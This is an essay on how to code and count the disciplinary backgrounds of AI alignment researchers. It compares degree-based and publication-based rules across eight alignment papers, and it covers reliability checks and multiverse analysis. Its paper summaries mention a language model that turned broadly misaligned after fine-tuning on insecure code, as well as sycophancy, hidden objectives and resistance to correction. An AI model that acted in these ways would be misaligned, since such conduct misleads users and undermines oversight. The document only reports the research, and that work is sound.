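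A researcher's camp also depends on how the coder defines the camps. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified 69,290 papers, put reliability and explainability in a separate class because both safety and ethics researchers claim those topics. Roytburg and Miller counted "robustness" and "explainability" as safety keywords, so some of their safety researchers would have been in that separate class.

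Roytburg and Miller deliberately measured co-authorship rather than citations, although people sometimes describe their study as if it measured citations. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), for example, says the study found "citation homophily". Roytburg and Miller point out that co-authorship misses the influence people have on each other through reading. Two groups who never write together could still cite each other constantly.

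Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) come closer to measuring that influence in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They used a language model to check whether each of 3,555 ethics and safety papers referred to the other field. It found no reference in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers, and most of the rest mentioned the other field only in passing. So the two fields seem to be separate in what people write about, as well as in whom they write with.

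Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection includes preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, but it may still miss discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They suspect that some of the tension between the fields arises because the fields draw on different disciplines in different proportions. They leave the question open because they did not code anyone's training.

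## Eight alignment papers coded under each rule

Eight well-known papers show how much the choice of rule can matter. They are hand-picked examples, so they can't show what share of all alignment research comes from outsiders. They also overlap in authorship, with Dario Amodei on four of the eight and Paul Christiano and Chris Olah on three each.

- In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues defined what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, and showed that one proposed way to build such a system fails.
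- In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out five practical research problems about accidents with machine-learning systems, such as harmful side effects.
- In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues scaled RLHF up to large neural networks.
- In the InstructGPT paper (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, and people then preferred a small version to the original model, which was over 100 times larger.
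- In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chatbot to be harmless by using written principles and an AI model's judgements in place of people's.
- In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues used tiny neural networks to show how a network can represent more features than it has neurons.
- In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it behave badly on unrelated questions.
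- In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent and test training methods, which reduced ten alignment failures in small language models.

### The coding rules

The main table codes each person by the most recent degree they have earned and counts only machine learning as the home discipline. A doctorate in computer science counts as machine learning if the research was on machine learning or learning theory. People without a degree get their own code, and "unknown" means the field of the degree isn't documented.

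"Most recent" here means as of now, not as of the paper's publication. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were still doctoral students when *Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016. Using the publication date instead would code them by their undergraduate subjects, although their doctoral research was probably more relevant.

The originator is whoever first published a description of the whole method. If the paper being coded was the first to describe it, the originator is whoever conceived the method, where this is known.

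Equal and harmonic shares are ranges, and they appear only for papers where most authors' training is known. The low end is the share if every author without a code is an insider, and the high end is the share if they are all outsiders.

### Long Ouyang's doctorate

Long Ouyang, first author on the InstructGPT paper, was a graduate student in a Stanford lab that combines psychology and computer science. His doctorate was probably in psychology, but no degree record confirms this.

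The best evidence is an early paper, *Semantic Coherence Facilitates Distributional Learning of Word Meanings* (Ouyang, Boroditsky and Frank, 2012). All three researchers listed Stanford's Department of Psychology as their address. The paper is about how people work out a new word's meaning from the words that appear with it, which is an ordinary psychology topic.

Stanford CoCoLab's website lists Ouyang among its alumni as "graduate student and post-doc", without a department. It names a department for 11 of the other 12 former graduate students: six were in psychology, three in computer science, one in electrical engineering and one in philosophy. Based on laboratory membership alone, psychology is Ouyang's most likely field, but this isn't certain.

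Noah Goodman, who runs the laboratory, was an assistant professor of psychology from 2010 to 2016, with only a courtesy appointment in computer science, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of Noah D. Goodman*. His post became a joint one in 2017. Ouyang had arrived by 2012, when Goodman's post was still in psychology, so this also points to psychology as Ouyang's field. But a student's field can differ from that of the head of the laboratory, and Goodman's doctorate is in mathematics, according to LawZero's *Noah Goodman*.

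Two later sources don't help much. *AI Researcher Long Ouyang* (Kumar, 2016) describes a grant of nearly $100,000 for work on AI safety and prints "Thesis Research" under Ouyang's name, but gives no department. *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) lists the psychology address under Frank's name and only an email address for Ouyang.

The table therefore lists Ouyang as a probable outsider. If a degree record showed that the doctorate was in computer science, the coder would have to check whether the thesis counted as machine learning.

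The paper's two named team leads are easier to code. Ryan Lowe, who is also the last author, has a doctorate in computer science from McGill University and worked on dialogue systems. Jan Leike wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning at the Australian National University. Crediting the leads therefore gives an outsider share of 0%.

Ouyang and colleagues call their work a "direct application" of RLHF to language models. They say they followed the procedure of two earlier papers, from 2019 and 2020, which had applied RLHF to continuing text in a given style and to summarising. Under the rule used here, the originators are either Knox and Stone or Akrour and colleagues, whose work is earlier still. Both groups are insiders.

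### The authors of the three earliest papers

Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, has a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics. He is an outsider under the narrow definition, because neither subject is machine learning. Stuart Armstrong, the last author, listed a philosophy affiliation but has an Oxford doctorate in mathematics. Both subjects are outside machine learning, so this conflict doesn't affect the main table, but it will matter when the boundary between insiders and outsiders moves.

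Eliezer Yudkowsky, the third author, has no degree, and Benja Fallenstein's degree is unknown. If the idea came from Yudkowsky rather than a wider group, a degree rule can't classify its originator either.

Amodei and Olah are joint first authors of *Concrete Problems*. Amodei's doctorate is in physics or biophysics, and Olah has no degree. Steinhardt, Christiano and John Schulman have doctorates in machine learning or learning theory. The last author is Dan Mané, whose degree is unknown. The paper brings together five problems with different histories, so it has no single originator to code.

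On the 2017 preferences paper, Christiano, Leike and Shane Legg are insiders. Legg wrote his thesis on the theory of machine intelligence. Amodei, the last author, is an outsider. The degrees of the other two, Tom Brown and Miljan Martic, are unknown. The paper has the same originator as InstructGPT.

### The authors of *Constitutional AI*, *Toy Models* and *Emergent Misalignment*

Yuntao Bai and Jared Kaplan are the first and last of 51 authors on *Constitutional AI*, and both trained as theoretical physicists. A flattering Hertz Foundation biography says Kaplan "helped pioneer" the method. That doesn't establish who had the idea, but Kaplan or Bai seems the most likely candidate, so the table counts the originator as a probable outsider.

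Nelson Elhage, the first author of *Toy Models*, worked as a software engineer before joining Anthropic. Elhage's degree is unknown. According to the paper's contribution statement, Olah, the last author, suggested the toy model and Elhage ran the experiments. The likely originator is therefore Olah, who has no degree.

For *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley's degree is unknown, and so is who had the idea for the paper. Owain Evans, the last author, has a doctorate in philosophy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is an outsider by degree, but his thesis was about computational models that infer people's preferences. A coder who checks whether a computer scientist's thesis was about machine learning could reasonably check a philosopher's thesis too, and might then count Evans as an insider.

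The codes for Soares, Armstrong, Steinhardt, Leike, Legg, Lowe, Bai and Evans are based on their commonly reported degrees. Anyone who reuses the table should check the degrees against university records.

### The authors of the August 2026 paper

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the last author of *Automated Researchers*, came from neuroscience. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Wiring up neural circuits at subcellular precision* calls Kirchner a graduate student in Julijana Gjorgjieva's group and describes a computer model of a nerve cell's dendrite. The Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* lists neuroscience and cognitive science as Kirchner's earlier fields. Neither source names a degree, so Kirchner is another probable outsider.

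The first author, Chen Yueh-Han, has an email address at New York University, but the field of Chen's degree is unknown. Jiaxin Wen, the second author, was a master's student at Tsinghua University who expected to graduate in 2025, according to Wen's personal website, which doesn't name the subject. Computer science is a reasonable guess for both, but coding a person's degree from the topic of their papers would mix up two rules this exercise is meant to compare.

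The originator is also hard to identify. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, joint first authors Wen and Liang Qiu and their colleagues had already built AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results. Those agents worked on a different problem, how to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Wen is also an author of the August 2026 paper, but Qiu appears only in its acknowledgements, so a count based on its byline would miss Qiu if the two were the originators. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2023 work by Leike and Ilya Sutskever on automating alignment research, so a coder looking for the source of the general idea could credit those two machine-learning specialists instead.

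Chen and colleagues built the system in this paper, but AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the 1,601 training methods it tested. A coder who credits whoever had the idea for a method would have to credit software, which has no degree or discipline. The other seven papers don't raise this problem.

A coder might still be able to trace these ideas to people by following the agents' references and crediting the researchers cited. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper about its method with at least five references. The agents also stayed close to published research. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others.

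Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers for comparison. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures that the researchers had worked on, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their performance. A rule based on the byline leaves out all 28 researchers, and the paper doesn't give their disciplines.

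### Results by latest degree

| Paper | First author | Last author | Likely originator | Equal shares | Harmonic shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | Outsider | Outsider | No degree | 50–100% (3 of 4 authors known) | 60–100% |
| *Concrete Problems* | Outsider | Unknown | No single originator | 17–50% (5 of 6 known) | 41–68% |
| *Human Preferences* | Insider | Outsider | Insider | 17–50% (4 of 6 known) | 7–31% |
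| InstructGPT | Probable outsider | Insider | Insider | Too few known | Too few known |
| *Constitutional AI* | Outsider | Outsider | Probable outsider | Too few known | Too few known |
| *Toy Models* | Unknown | No degree | No degree | Too few known | Too few known |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | Unknown | Outsider | Unknown | Too few known | Too few known |
| *Automated Researchers* | Unknown | Probable outsider | Unknown | Too few known | Too few known |

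Four of the five first authors with a code are outsiders (80%), as are five of the six last authors (83%). If everyone without a code were an insider, outsiders would be 50% of first authors and 63% of last authors across all eight papers. If everyone without a code were an outsider, both shares would be 88%. So if the probable codes are right, outsiders have at least half of the credit under either rule, whatever the missing degrees are.

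Coding by first author and coding by last author give nearly the same totals, but they classify some papers differently. Four papers have codes for both the first and last author. *Corrigibility* and *Constitutional AI* have outsiders in both positions. The preferences paper has an insider first and an outsider last, and InstructGPT has the reverse. Switching from first to last authors changes the result for two of the four papers, but the share coded as outsider stays at 75% because the changes cancel out.

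Weighting by byline position can change an author's credit substantially. Amodei is one of six authors on two of the papers, so an equal split gives Amodei 17% of the credit for each. The harmonic formula gives 41% for *Concrete Problems*, where Amodei is listed first, and 7% for the preferences paper, where Amodei is listed last. The bylines are no evidence that Amodei did six times as much on the first paper as on the second.

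Full and fractional counting give similar results here. Across the three papers with enough known authors, outsiders get 25% to 63% of the credit under full counting and 28% to 67% under fractional counting. The teams had only four or six members, so neither method gives any paper an unusually large weight. *Constitutional AI* has 51 authors, so the choice of method would matter much more if their degrees were known.

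### Results by publication record

Another way to code the same people is by the field they published in most during the five years before each paper. The codes below come from their better-known work, not a complete count of their publications, so the close cases could change.

Ouyang's code changes. Ouyang and Frank studied how a machine-learning program could use the way people teach. They asked 40 people to choose examples that would help a friend learn a text pattern, such as a five-digit postcode. They then built a program on the assumption that its examples came from a helpful teacher, and it generally learned better than one built without that assumption. This paper could count as psychology or machine learning, but machine learning fits better because Ouyang then co-wrote the 2020 paper on training language models to summarise with human feedback and a similar 2021 paper about books.

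The new code may hide a contribution from psychology. In 2016 Ouyang was using research on how people interpret each other to help computers work out what users wanted. He told Kumar that AI systems should understand "what the operators mean, as opposed to merely what they say". InstructGPT had much the same aim. The similarity doesn't show that his earlier research shaped the paper, but under the publication rule he would count as an insider even if it had.

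Bai and Kaplan also become insiders, since by late 2022 they had written many papers on language models. Evans had published mainly on language models for several years before *Emergent Misalignment*. Kirchner's paper with Gjorgjieva, *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites*, came out in June 2021, just before the five-year period began. Kirchner's later work includes a method for supervising strong models with weaker ones and tests for hidden objectives in language models.

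Publication records also fill most of the gaps left by missing degrees. ML Anthology, a database of machine-learning publications, lists several papers by Chen at major conferences, on subjects such as monitoring language models. Elhage and Betley had both written about language models before the papers coded here. Mané and Olah co-wrote the paper that introduced TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. All five are insiders under this rule.

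Soares, Armstrong and Amodei remain outsiders. Soares had written about logic and decision theory, and Armstrong about AI risk and forecasting. Even by 2017, Amodei had published more on networks of nerve cells than on machine learning. Christiano's record before the preferences paper includes learning theory, algorithms and logic, so it is too mixed to code with confidence.

The outsider share falls to two of seven coded first authors (29%) and two of eight last authors (25%). *Automated Researchers* now has only insider authors, so an equal split gives outsiders 0% of that paper. When authors are coded by degree, outsiders' share of it could have been anywhere from 33% to 100%.

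### Results with the broad home discipline

When people are coded by latest degree, adding statistics, mathematics and the rest of computer science to the home discipline changes the codes of only two people in the first-author and last-author columns, both on *Corrigibility*. Armstrong, whose doctorate is in mathematics, becomes an insider. Soares becomes half an outsider because the home discipline now includes computer science but not economics.

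The outsider share falls from 80% to 70% for first authors and from 83% to 67% for last authors. Physics, psychology, neuroscience and philosophy are outside both versions of the boundary, so most outsiders are still counted as outsiders. The change could be much larger in a sample with more mathematicians and complexity theorists.

The broad definition also settles how to classify Christiano's publication record, because it includes algorithms, logic and learning theory. But it makes Soares's record harder to classify, since decision theory is partly mathematics and partly philosophy. The table gives the result for each combination. The percentages cover only coded papers, and the ranges in brackets show what the percentages could be if the rest were coded.

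| Discipline rule | First author | Last author | Likely originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest degree, narrow home discipline | 80% of 5 papers (50–88%) | 83% of 6 (63–88%) | 33% of 3 (13–75%) |
| Latest degree, broad home discipline | 70% of 5 (44–81%) | 67% of 6 (50–75%) | 33% of 3 (13–75%) |
| Publication record, narrow | 29% of 7 (25–38%) | 25% of 8 | 17% of 6 (13–38%) |
| Publication record, broad | 14% of 7 (13–25%) | 25% of 8 | 0% of 5 (0–38%) |

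The originator column for publication records is based on the assumptions that Kaplan or Bai conceived *Constitutional AI* and that Wen and Qiu originated the method in *Automated Researchers*. It leaves out *Concrete Problems* and *Emergent Misalignment*, whose originators are unknown. In the last row it also leaves out *Corrigibility*, because Yudkowsky's writing is as hard to classify as Soares's.

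### Which choice moves the total more

In these eight papers, the outsider share depends much more on the discipline rule than on whether a paper is coded by its first or last author. Under the narrow definition, using publication records instead of degrees lowers the share by 51 percentage points for first authors and 58 for last authors. Switching from first to last authors changes it by only three points when people are coded by degree, and by four when they are coded by publications.

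Some of the large drop could come from people whom the publication rule can classify but the degree rule cannot. A fairer comparison includes only people with a clear code under both rules. All four such first authors (Soares, Amodei, Ouyang and Bai) are outsiders by degree, but only Soares and Amodei are outsiders by publication record. Among the six such last authors, the number of outsiders falls from five to two. Switching rules still lowers the share of outsiders by about 50 percentage points among both first and last authors.

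Crediting the originator also lowers the share by degree, from 80% to 33%, but those figures cover different papers. On the three papers with a degree code for both the first author and the originator, the share falls from 67% to 33%, entirely because credit for InstructGPT moves from Ouyang to the earlier researchers in reinforcement learning. A change in one paper is too little evidence to say whether the originator rule usually favours insiders.

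The ranking of the choices also depends partly on Ouyang. If his doctorate counted as machine learning, the outsider share of first authors by degree would fall from 80% to 60%. The gap between first and last authors would grow from 3 to 23 points, and the gap between degrees and publications for first authors would shrink from 51 to 31 points. The discipline rule would still matter more than the choice between first and last author, but by much less.

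The effect of switching from degrees to publication records also depends on the paper's date. In the three papers from 2015 to 2017, the switch doesn't turn any first or last author from an outsider into an insider. In the later papers, it changes the codes of Ouyang, Bai, Kaplan, Evans and Kirchner. The early outsiders had only recently arrived or were publishing outside machine learning, while the later ones had been writing about language models for years. A tally by publication record could therefore show outsiders disappearing from alignment even if people from other disciplines kept joining at the same rate.

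### Which papers flip

A paper flips if a change of rule turns its credited author from an outsider into an insider, or the reverse. Seven of the eight papers flip at least once:

- *Corrigibility* has outsiders at both ends of the byline by degree and by publication record, as long as the home discipline is narrow. With the broad one, its last author becomes an insider by degree.
- *Concrete Problems* always has an outsider as first author, but its last author is an insider by publication record.
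- The preferences paper flips between its first and last authors when the coder uses degrees.
- InstructGPT flips in the same way, and its first author also flips when the coder switches to publication records.
- *Constitutional AI* has outsiders at both ends by degree and insiders at both ends by publication record.
- *Emergent Misalignment* and *Automated Researchers* have last authors who are outsiders by degree and insiders by publication record.

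*Toy Models* never flips, but only because the degree rule can't classify Elhage or Olah. If people without a degree counted as outsiders, the paper would flip for the same reason as the other recent papers.

The rules agree more often once the coder uses publication records. Under the narrow definition, all five papers from 2022 onwards have insiders as both first and last author, so coding by either position gives the same result. The only remaining outsiders in either position are Soares and Armstrong on *Corrigibility* and Amodei on the two papers from 2016 and 2017. If Amodei's work at Google and Baidu counted as a move into machine learning, *Corrigibility* would be the only one of the eight papers with a clear outsider in either position.

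## Which rule fits which question, and how to check the coding

In the eight recoded papers, coding authors by publication record instead of degree lowered the outsider share by about 50 percentage points. Neither figure is wrong, because degrees show which field people trained in and publication records show what they were already working on. Two people who quote different figures may agree about every author but be answering different questions.

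*More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) gives a much larger example. It compares researchers in five fields who started publishing in the late 1990s with those who started in the early 2010s, over the first ten years of each career. The later group appeared on 22% to 46% more papers, depending on the field. But when Leibel divided credit for each paper among its authors, the change ranged from a fall of 9% to a rise of 8%.

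Young researchers have longer CVs than they used to, although in most fields they don't produce more. Bigger teams explain the gap. If 100 researchers write 100 papers with three authors each, the average CV lists three papers. If each paper has five authors instead, the average CV lists five.

### Four questions

People usually argue about the disciplines of alignment researchers for one of four reasons, and each needs different coding.

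| Question | Who gets credit | How to code discipline | What the tally can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom should the field recruit? | Everyone who contributed | By background on entering alignment | How the next recruits would do |
| What training should a funder pay for? | Everyone who contributed | By subjects studied, with dates | How the same people would have done without it |
| Who deserves credit for a paper? | Whoever did the work or had the idea | Only needed for adding up afterwards | How to weigh an idea against a year of engineering |
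| Did another discipline's knowledge help? | Nobody | By the paper's sources and methods | Whether the team would have managed without it |

A recruiter wants to know what people could do before they started alignment work, so the coder should record each person's discipline at that point and never update it. Jared Kaplan, for example, stays coded as a physicist no matter how many papers on language models he writes.

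The recruiter also needs a headcount. If ten of 100 researchers are physicists and they hold 20% of the credit, the average physicist has produced 2.25 times as much as the average non-physicist. But this figure covers only physicists who chose to move into alignment, and the next ten might be less keen or less suited to it.

A funder's question is harder, because it is about what a course adds. Researchers with psychology degrees may do well because they know psychology, or because people curious enough to change subject do well anyway. A count by degree can help a funder choose which subjects to test, but the funder can't use it to estimate how much a course in any of them would help.

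Credit for a paper goes to people, so their disciplines matter only if someone later adds up the credit by discipline. In the studies that Gauffriau examined, researchers who counted only first, last or corresponding authors did so to measure an author's role. Those rules are sensible for that purpose, but a contribution statement usually describes roles better.

Anyone asking whether another discipline's knowledge helped should look at the paper's content instead of its writers' backgrounds. The 2017 RLHF paper used a formula from statistics without a statistician's help, and a physicist can write an alignment paper that contains no physics.

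### The debate on recruiting physicists

People mixed several of these questions together in a debate that began in December 2024, when alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) on LessWrong. Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter most, partly because the field rewards visible progress. He illustrates this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves into governance. Bob picks an easier problem, gets some results, and keeps his funding.

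Wentworth blames much of this on recruitment through university clubs linked to effective altruism. In his view, these clubs mostly bring in ordinary science and engineering students, who can't see where to start on the hard problems. He wants people with roughly the intelligence and technical skill of a "physics postdoc". He doesn't require the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. But he thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, doesn't give people the same general skill.

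One commenter replied that recruiting for raw ability had already failed. The commenter had organised a symposium on corrigibility in France and invited medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective universities. The people who did well in alignment over the long term were those who were motivated, had read the community's main texts, and were willing to share their work online, rather than the top students.

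The two sides have slightly different people in mind. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explained that he meant physicists mostly because they know so much applied mathematics, although they also need raw intelligence. An Olympiad medallist has the intelligence but may not yet have studied the mathematics. The commenter's experience therefore counts against recruiting for talent alone, but is less relevant to people who have used applied mathematics for ten years. The commenter expected critics to object that the recruits were too young, but thought even this limited experience was better evidence than Wentworth's speculation.

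Neither side has strong evidence. The commenter was recalling one recruitment effort with no comparison group. Wentworth relies on his own impressions, including those of people at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference. Attendees have already chosen the field, so they may be quite unlike physicists in general.

A tally by degree would not help much. If it showed that physicists had produced a surprisingly large share of alignment research, there would be at least four possible reasons:

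- Physics departments admit unusually able people.
- A physics doctorate teaches a lot of applied mathematics.
- Knowledge of physics itself is useful in alignment.
- Physicists who change fields are unusually motivated.

Each reason supports a different recruiting policy. If ability matters, a recruiter should test for it and ignore degrees. If applied mathematics matters, many engineers would do just as well. Only the third reason favours physicists as such, but the code "doctorate in physics" is the same in all four cases. The code also misses people who gained the skill without the degree. A rule based on highest degree would code Wentworth as having a bachelor's, although he says his own studies resemble a home-made doctoral programme.

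### Disagreements that remain

Specifying the question settles some disputes but leaves others. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post marked it down, partly because it was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme. Anyone with the programme's records could check that. The reviewer also argued that much of the work Wentworth dismisses is a sensible choice of problems that people can solve. Coding can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about which research is valuable.

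It still affects the tally, because a count of papers includes Bob's results but not Alice's months on the harder problem. If Wentworth is right, the count rewards the behaviour he complains about, and physicists working on hard problems could look unproductive. If the reviewer is right, Bob's papers deserve their credit. A second reviewer, who liked the post better, thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem.

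Similarly, two people can agree that a psychologist suggested an experiment over lunch and that an engineer spent a year running it, and still divide the credit differently. It is hard to tell whether outside knowledge helped, because nobody can observe what the team would have done without it.

### Having two people code the same authors

Whatever the question, a coding rule is of little use if two people who apply it get different results. The usual check is to have two coders classify the same authors separately and compare their answers. The percentage on which they agree makes them look better than they are, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

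kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. You can calculate chance agreement by multiplying the shares of items that the two coders put in each category, then adding up the results.

Seckin and Varol (2022), in *Academic Support Network Reflects Doctoral Experience and Productivity*, did something close to coding disciplines. They wanted to compare doctoral students across five broad disciplines, but the database listed 572 different dissertation subjects. Each of them assigned every subject to a discipline separately. They agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.75, which implies a chance agreement of 40%:

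(0.85 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.75

If the coders had used all five disciplines equally often, chance agreement would have been only 20%, so they must have used some disciplines much more than others. They disagreed about roughly 86 subjects, even though each came with a name. Coding people who have changed fields is probably harder.

Kappa is most useful when one category is much larger than the rest. Suppose two coders classify 100 authors and each finds ten outsiders, but only five names are on both lists. The coders agree about 90% of the authors, which looks high, but they would agree about 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Both would publish an outsider share of 10%, and readers would not know that the coders disagreed about half the names on each list.

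A high kappa doesn't show that the codes are correct, since both coders may have relied on the same mistaken biography.

### Bounds for unknown backgrounds

Some authors' backgrounds will stay unknown even after two careful searches. As with the eight recoded papers, the coder can give a range by counting all the unknown authors first as insiders and then as outsiders. With 30 outsiders, 50 insiders and 20 unknown, the outsider share is between 30% and 50%. Dropping the unknown authors gives a single figure, 37.5% (30 out of 80), but it could easily be wrong because engineers without doctorates leave fewer public records than professors do.

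The range is as wide as the unknown share, here 20 percentage points. Looking people up will narrow it, but adding more papers won't if a fifth of their authors are also unknown. If the coder traces ten of the 20 unknown authors and finds four outsiders and six insiders, the range shrinks to 34–44%, so outsiders are certainly a minority of the authors in the tally.

When authors carry different weights, the same method works with credits instead of people. The coder can also use the weights to decide whom to look up first. Under fractional counting, a forum post's sole author is worth as much effort as a company paper's 50 authors combined.

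### Running every defensible combination

Multiverse analysis shows how much the result depends on the coder's choice of rules, which bounds for missing facts don't show. It runs the same analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Specification-curve analysis is similar and usually plots the results from lowest to highest.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) applies the method to a dispute over whether small teams produce more disruptive research. A paper counts as disruptive if later work cites it without citing the sources it built on. One earlier study had found that small teams were more disruptive, and another the opposite. The two studies used different data, different statistical adjustments and different time limits for counting citations, so nobody could tell which choice had caused the disagreement.

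Leibel and Bornmann combined five versions of the disruption measure, four time limits and four yes-or-no choices, which makes 320 models. Small teams were significantly more disruptive in 222 of them (69%) and significantly less disruptive in 38 (12%). The methods of the two original studies still gave opposite results when applied to the same data, so different data can't fully explain the disagreement. Three choices mattered far more than the rest: which version of the measure to use, whether to adjust for how often each paper was cited, and whether to compare papers by the same author. After limiting the analysis to models they considered equally valid, Leibel and Bornmann found that small teams were reliably more disruptive, but by so little that it may not matter in practice.

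The set should include only rules that could reasonably answer the same question. First-author and last-author counts, for instance, may differ widely only because they measure different roles.

Suppose someone asks how much alignment research comes from people who trained outside machine learning. The question already calls for a degree rule, but the coder still has to choose a credit rule, a boundary, and a way to treat people without degrees. These invented results cover all eight combinations:

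| Credit rule | Home discipline | People without degrees are insiders | People without degrees are outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Narrow | 42% | 52% |
| Equal shares | Broad | 30% | 40% |
| Harmonic | Narrow | 46% | 56% |
| Harmonic | Broad | 34% | 44% |

The outsider share ranges from 30% to 56%. Where the boundary is drawn changes it by 12 points, and the treatment of people without degrees changes it by 10. The rule for sharing credit changes it by only 4, so it is hardly worth debating.

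Outsiders have a majority in two of the eight combinations, but this does not mean the probability of an outsider majority is 25%. Adding two more formulas similar to harmonic counting would change that percentage without adding evidence. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a dispute over this kind of counting. Researchers ran 3.6 billion combinations in one multiverse analysis and concluded from the number of significant results that political science research was fragile. Scholars tend to reject this test of robustness and focus more on the combinations themselves.

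Leibel's study of early-career researchers uses a summary that takes account of both statistical error and the choice of method:

robustness ratio = average estimate ÷ √(sampling error² + spread between combinations²)

A trend counts as robust if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Leibel tried 16 combinations in each field and found a robust trend only in the life sciences, where output fell and the ratio was −3.18. The 8% rise mentioned earlier was in chemistry and materials science, where the ratio was 0.18. In the health sciences, output generally rose slightly in the OpenAlex database and fell slightly in Scopus. An alignment tally should try more than one collection of papers, particularly since OpenAlex has missed Anthropic's papers.

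The same approach could help with interdisciplinarity measures, as *Specification uncertainty* (2024) suggests.

### Stating the rules

Readers can't make any of these checks unless they know which rules the coder used, and bibliometric researchers have often left them out. Gauffriau and Larsen wrote in 2005 that counting methods must be stated. In 2008 Larsen reviewed 85 papers that counted publications, from two specialist conferences on the statistical study of science. Only 31% reported their counting method and 6% gave a reason for it, according to Donner and Vincent-Lamarre.

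The figures are old, and practice may have improved since. But in 2020 Gauffriau still found no common standard for describing counting methods, and many recent textbooks had no chapter on them.

A coder can report the rules and the reliability check in a sentence or two. The report might read, "Outsiders hold 34–44% of the credit for 120 papers, with credit split equally among each paper's authors, authors coded by their latest degree at publication, and only machine learning counted as the home discipline. Kappa was 0.75 on 60 authors coded twice." Publishing the coding sheet, with a source for each code, would let others apply different rules.

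It is also better to write the rules down before looking anyone up. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is an example from within the field. Navaie registered a plan to code at least 30 alignment papers, drawn at random from four areas, including RLHF and interpretability. Two people will code each paper under a rule that limits what evidence they may use, and Navaie will publicly record any departure from the plan. The study codes research practices, such as whether anyone has independently checked a paper's main claim, but a tally of disciplines could use most of the same design.

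Navaie has so far coded ten papers alone as a pilot. None reported an independent check, but with so few papers the true rate could be as high as 28%. The plan's minimum of 30 papers would also be too few for many questions about disciplines. If 12 of 30 first authors were outsiders, the 95% confidence interval around the 40% estimate would be about 25% to 58%. With 120 outsiders out of 300, the interval would be about 35% to 46%, narrow enough to say that outsiders were a minority.

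In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers on a scale from 0 to 2, and a second coder scored three of them. They agreed on 83% of 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement, which makes sense for ordered scores. It would also suit outsider values of 0, ½ and 1, but not a list of disciplines, which has no order. Three papers are too few to show that the scoring is reliable, and Navaie plans to add coders from different disciplines. A disciplinary tally needs such coders even more, because two machine-learning specialists may have the same idea of where their field ends.

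When the evidence is unclear, the audit's coders give the lower score and write down why. Researchers counting disciplines should also write down the reason, but they should code the person as unknown, because treating doubtful cases as insiders would lower the outsider share whenever records were poor.

### Data that would settle more

Better records could answer several of the remaining factual questions. The most useful would probably be a short survey asking authors what they contributed to a paper, what knowledge they used, and where they learned it. A physicist might answer that they used linear algebra from an undergraduate course and nothing from their doctorate. Many such answers would help separate knowledge of physics from general mathematical skill, although people don't always know where their ideas came from.

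Recruiters also need to know about people who tried alignment and left, because a count of papers includes only those who wrote one. Application records from funders and training programmes could show how many physicists, psychologists and others started. Testing applicants' mathematics and reasoning before they begin would let recruiters compare physicists with equally skilled people from other subjects.

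A programme with more good applicants than places could find out what training adds by choosing among the borderline ones by lottery and following both groups for several years. The groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a large later difference would probably be due to the training. One programme might need several rounds to get enough people.

The value of the work is the hardest thing to measure. Researchers who share Wentworth's view of the field and researchers who reject it could rate the same papers without seeing the authors' names. If both groups rated physicists' papers highly, that would be good evidence for recruiting more physicists. If only those who share his view did, the two groups would still disagree about what alignment research needs, and coding more degrees would not resolve that.
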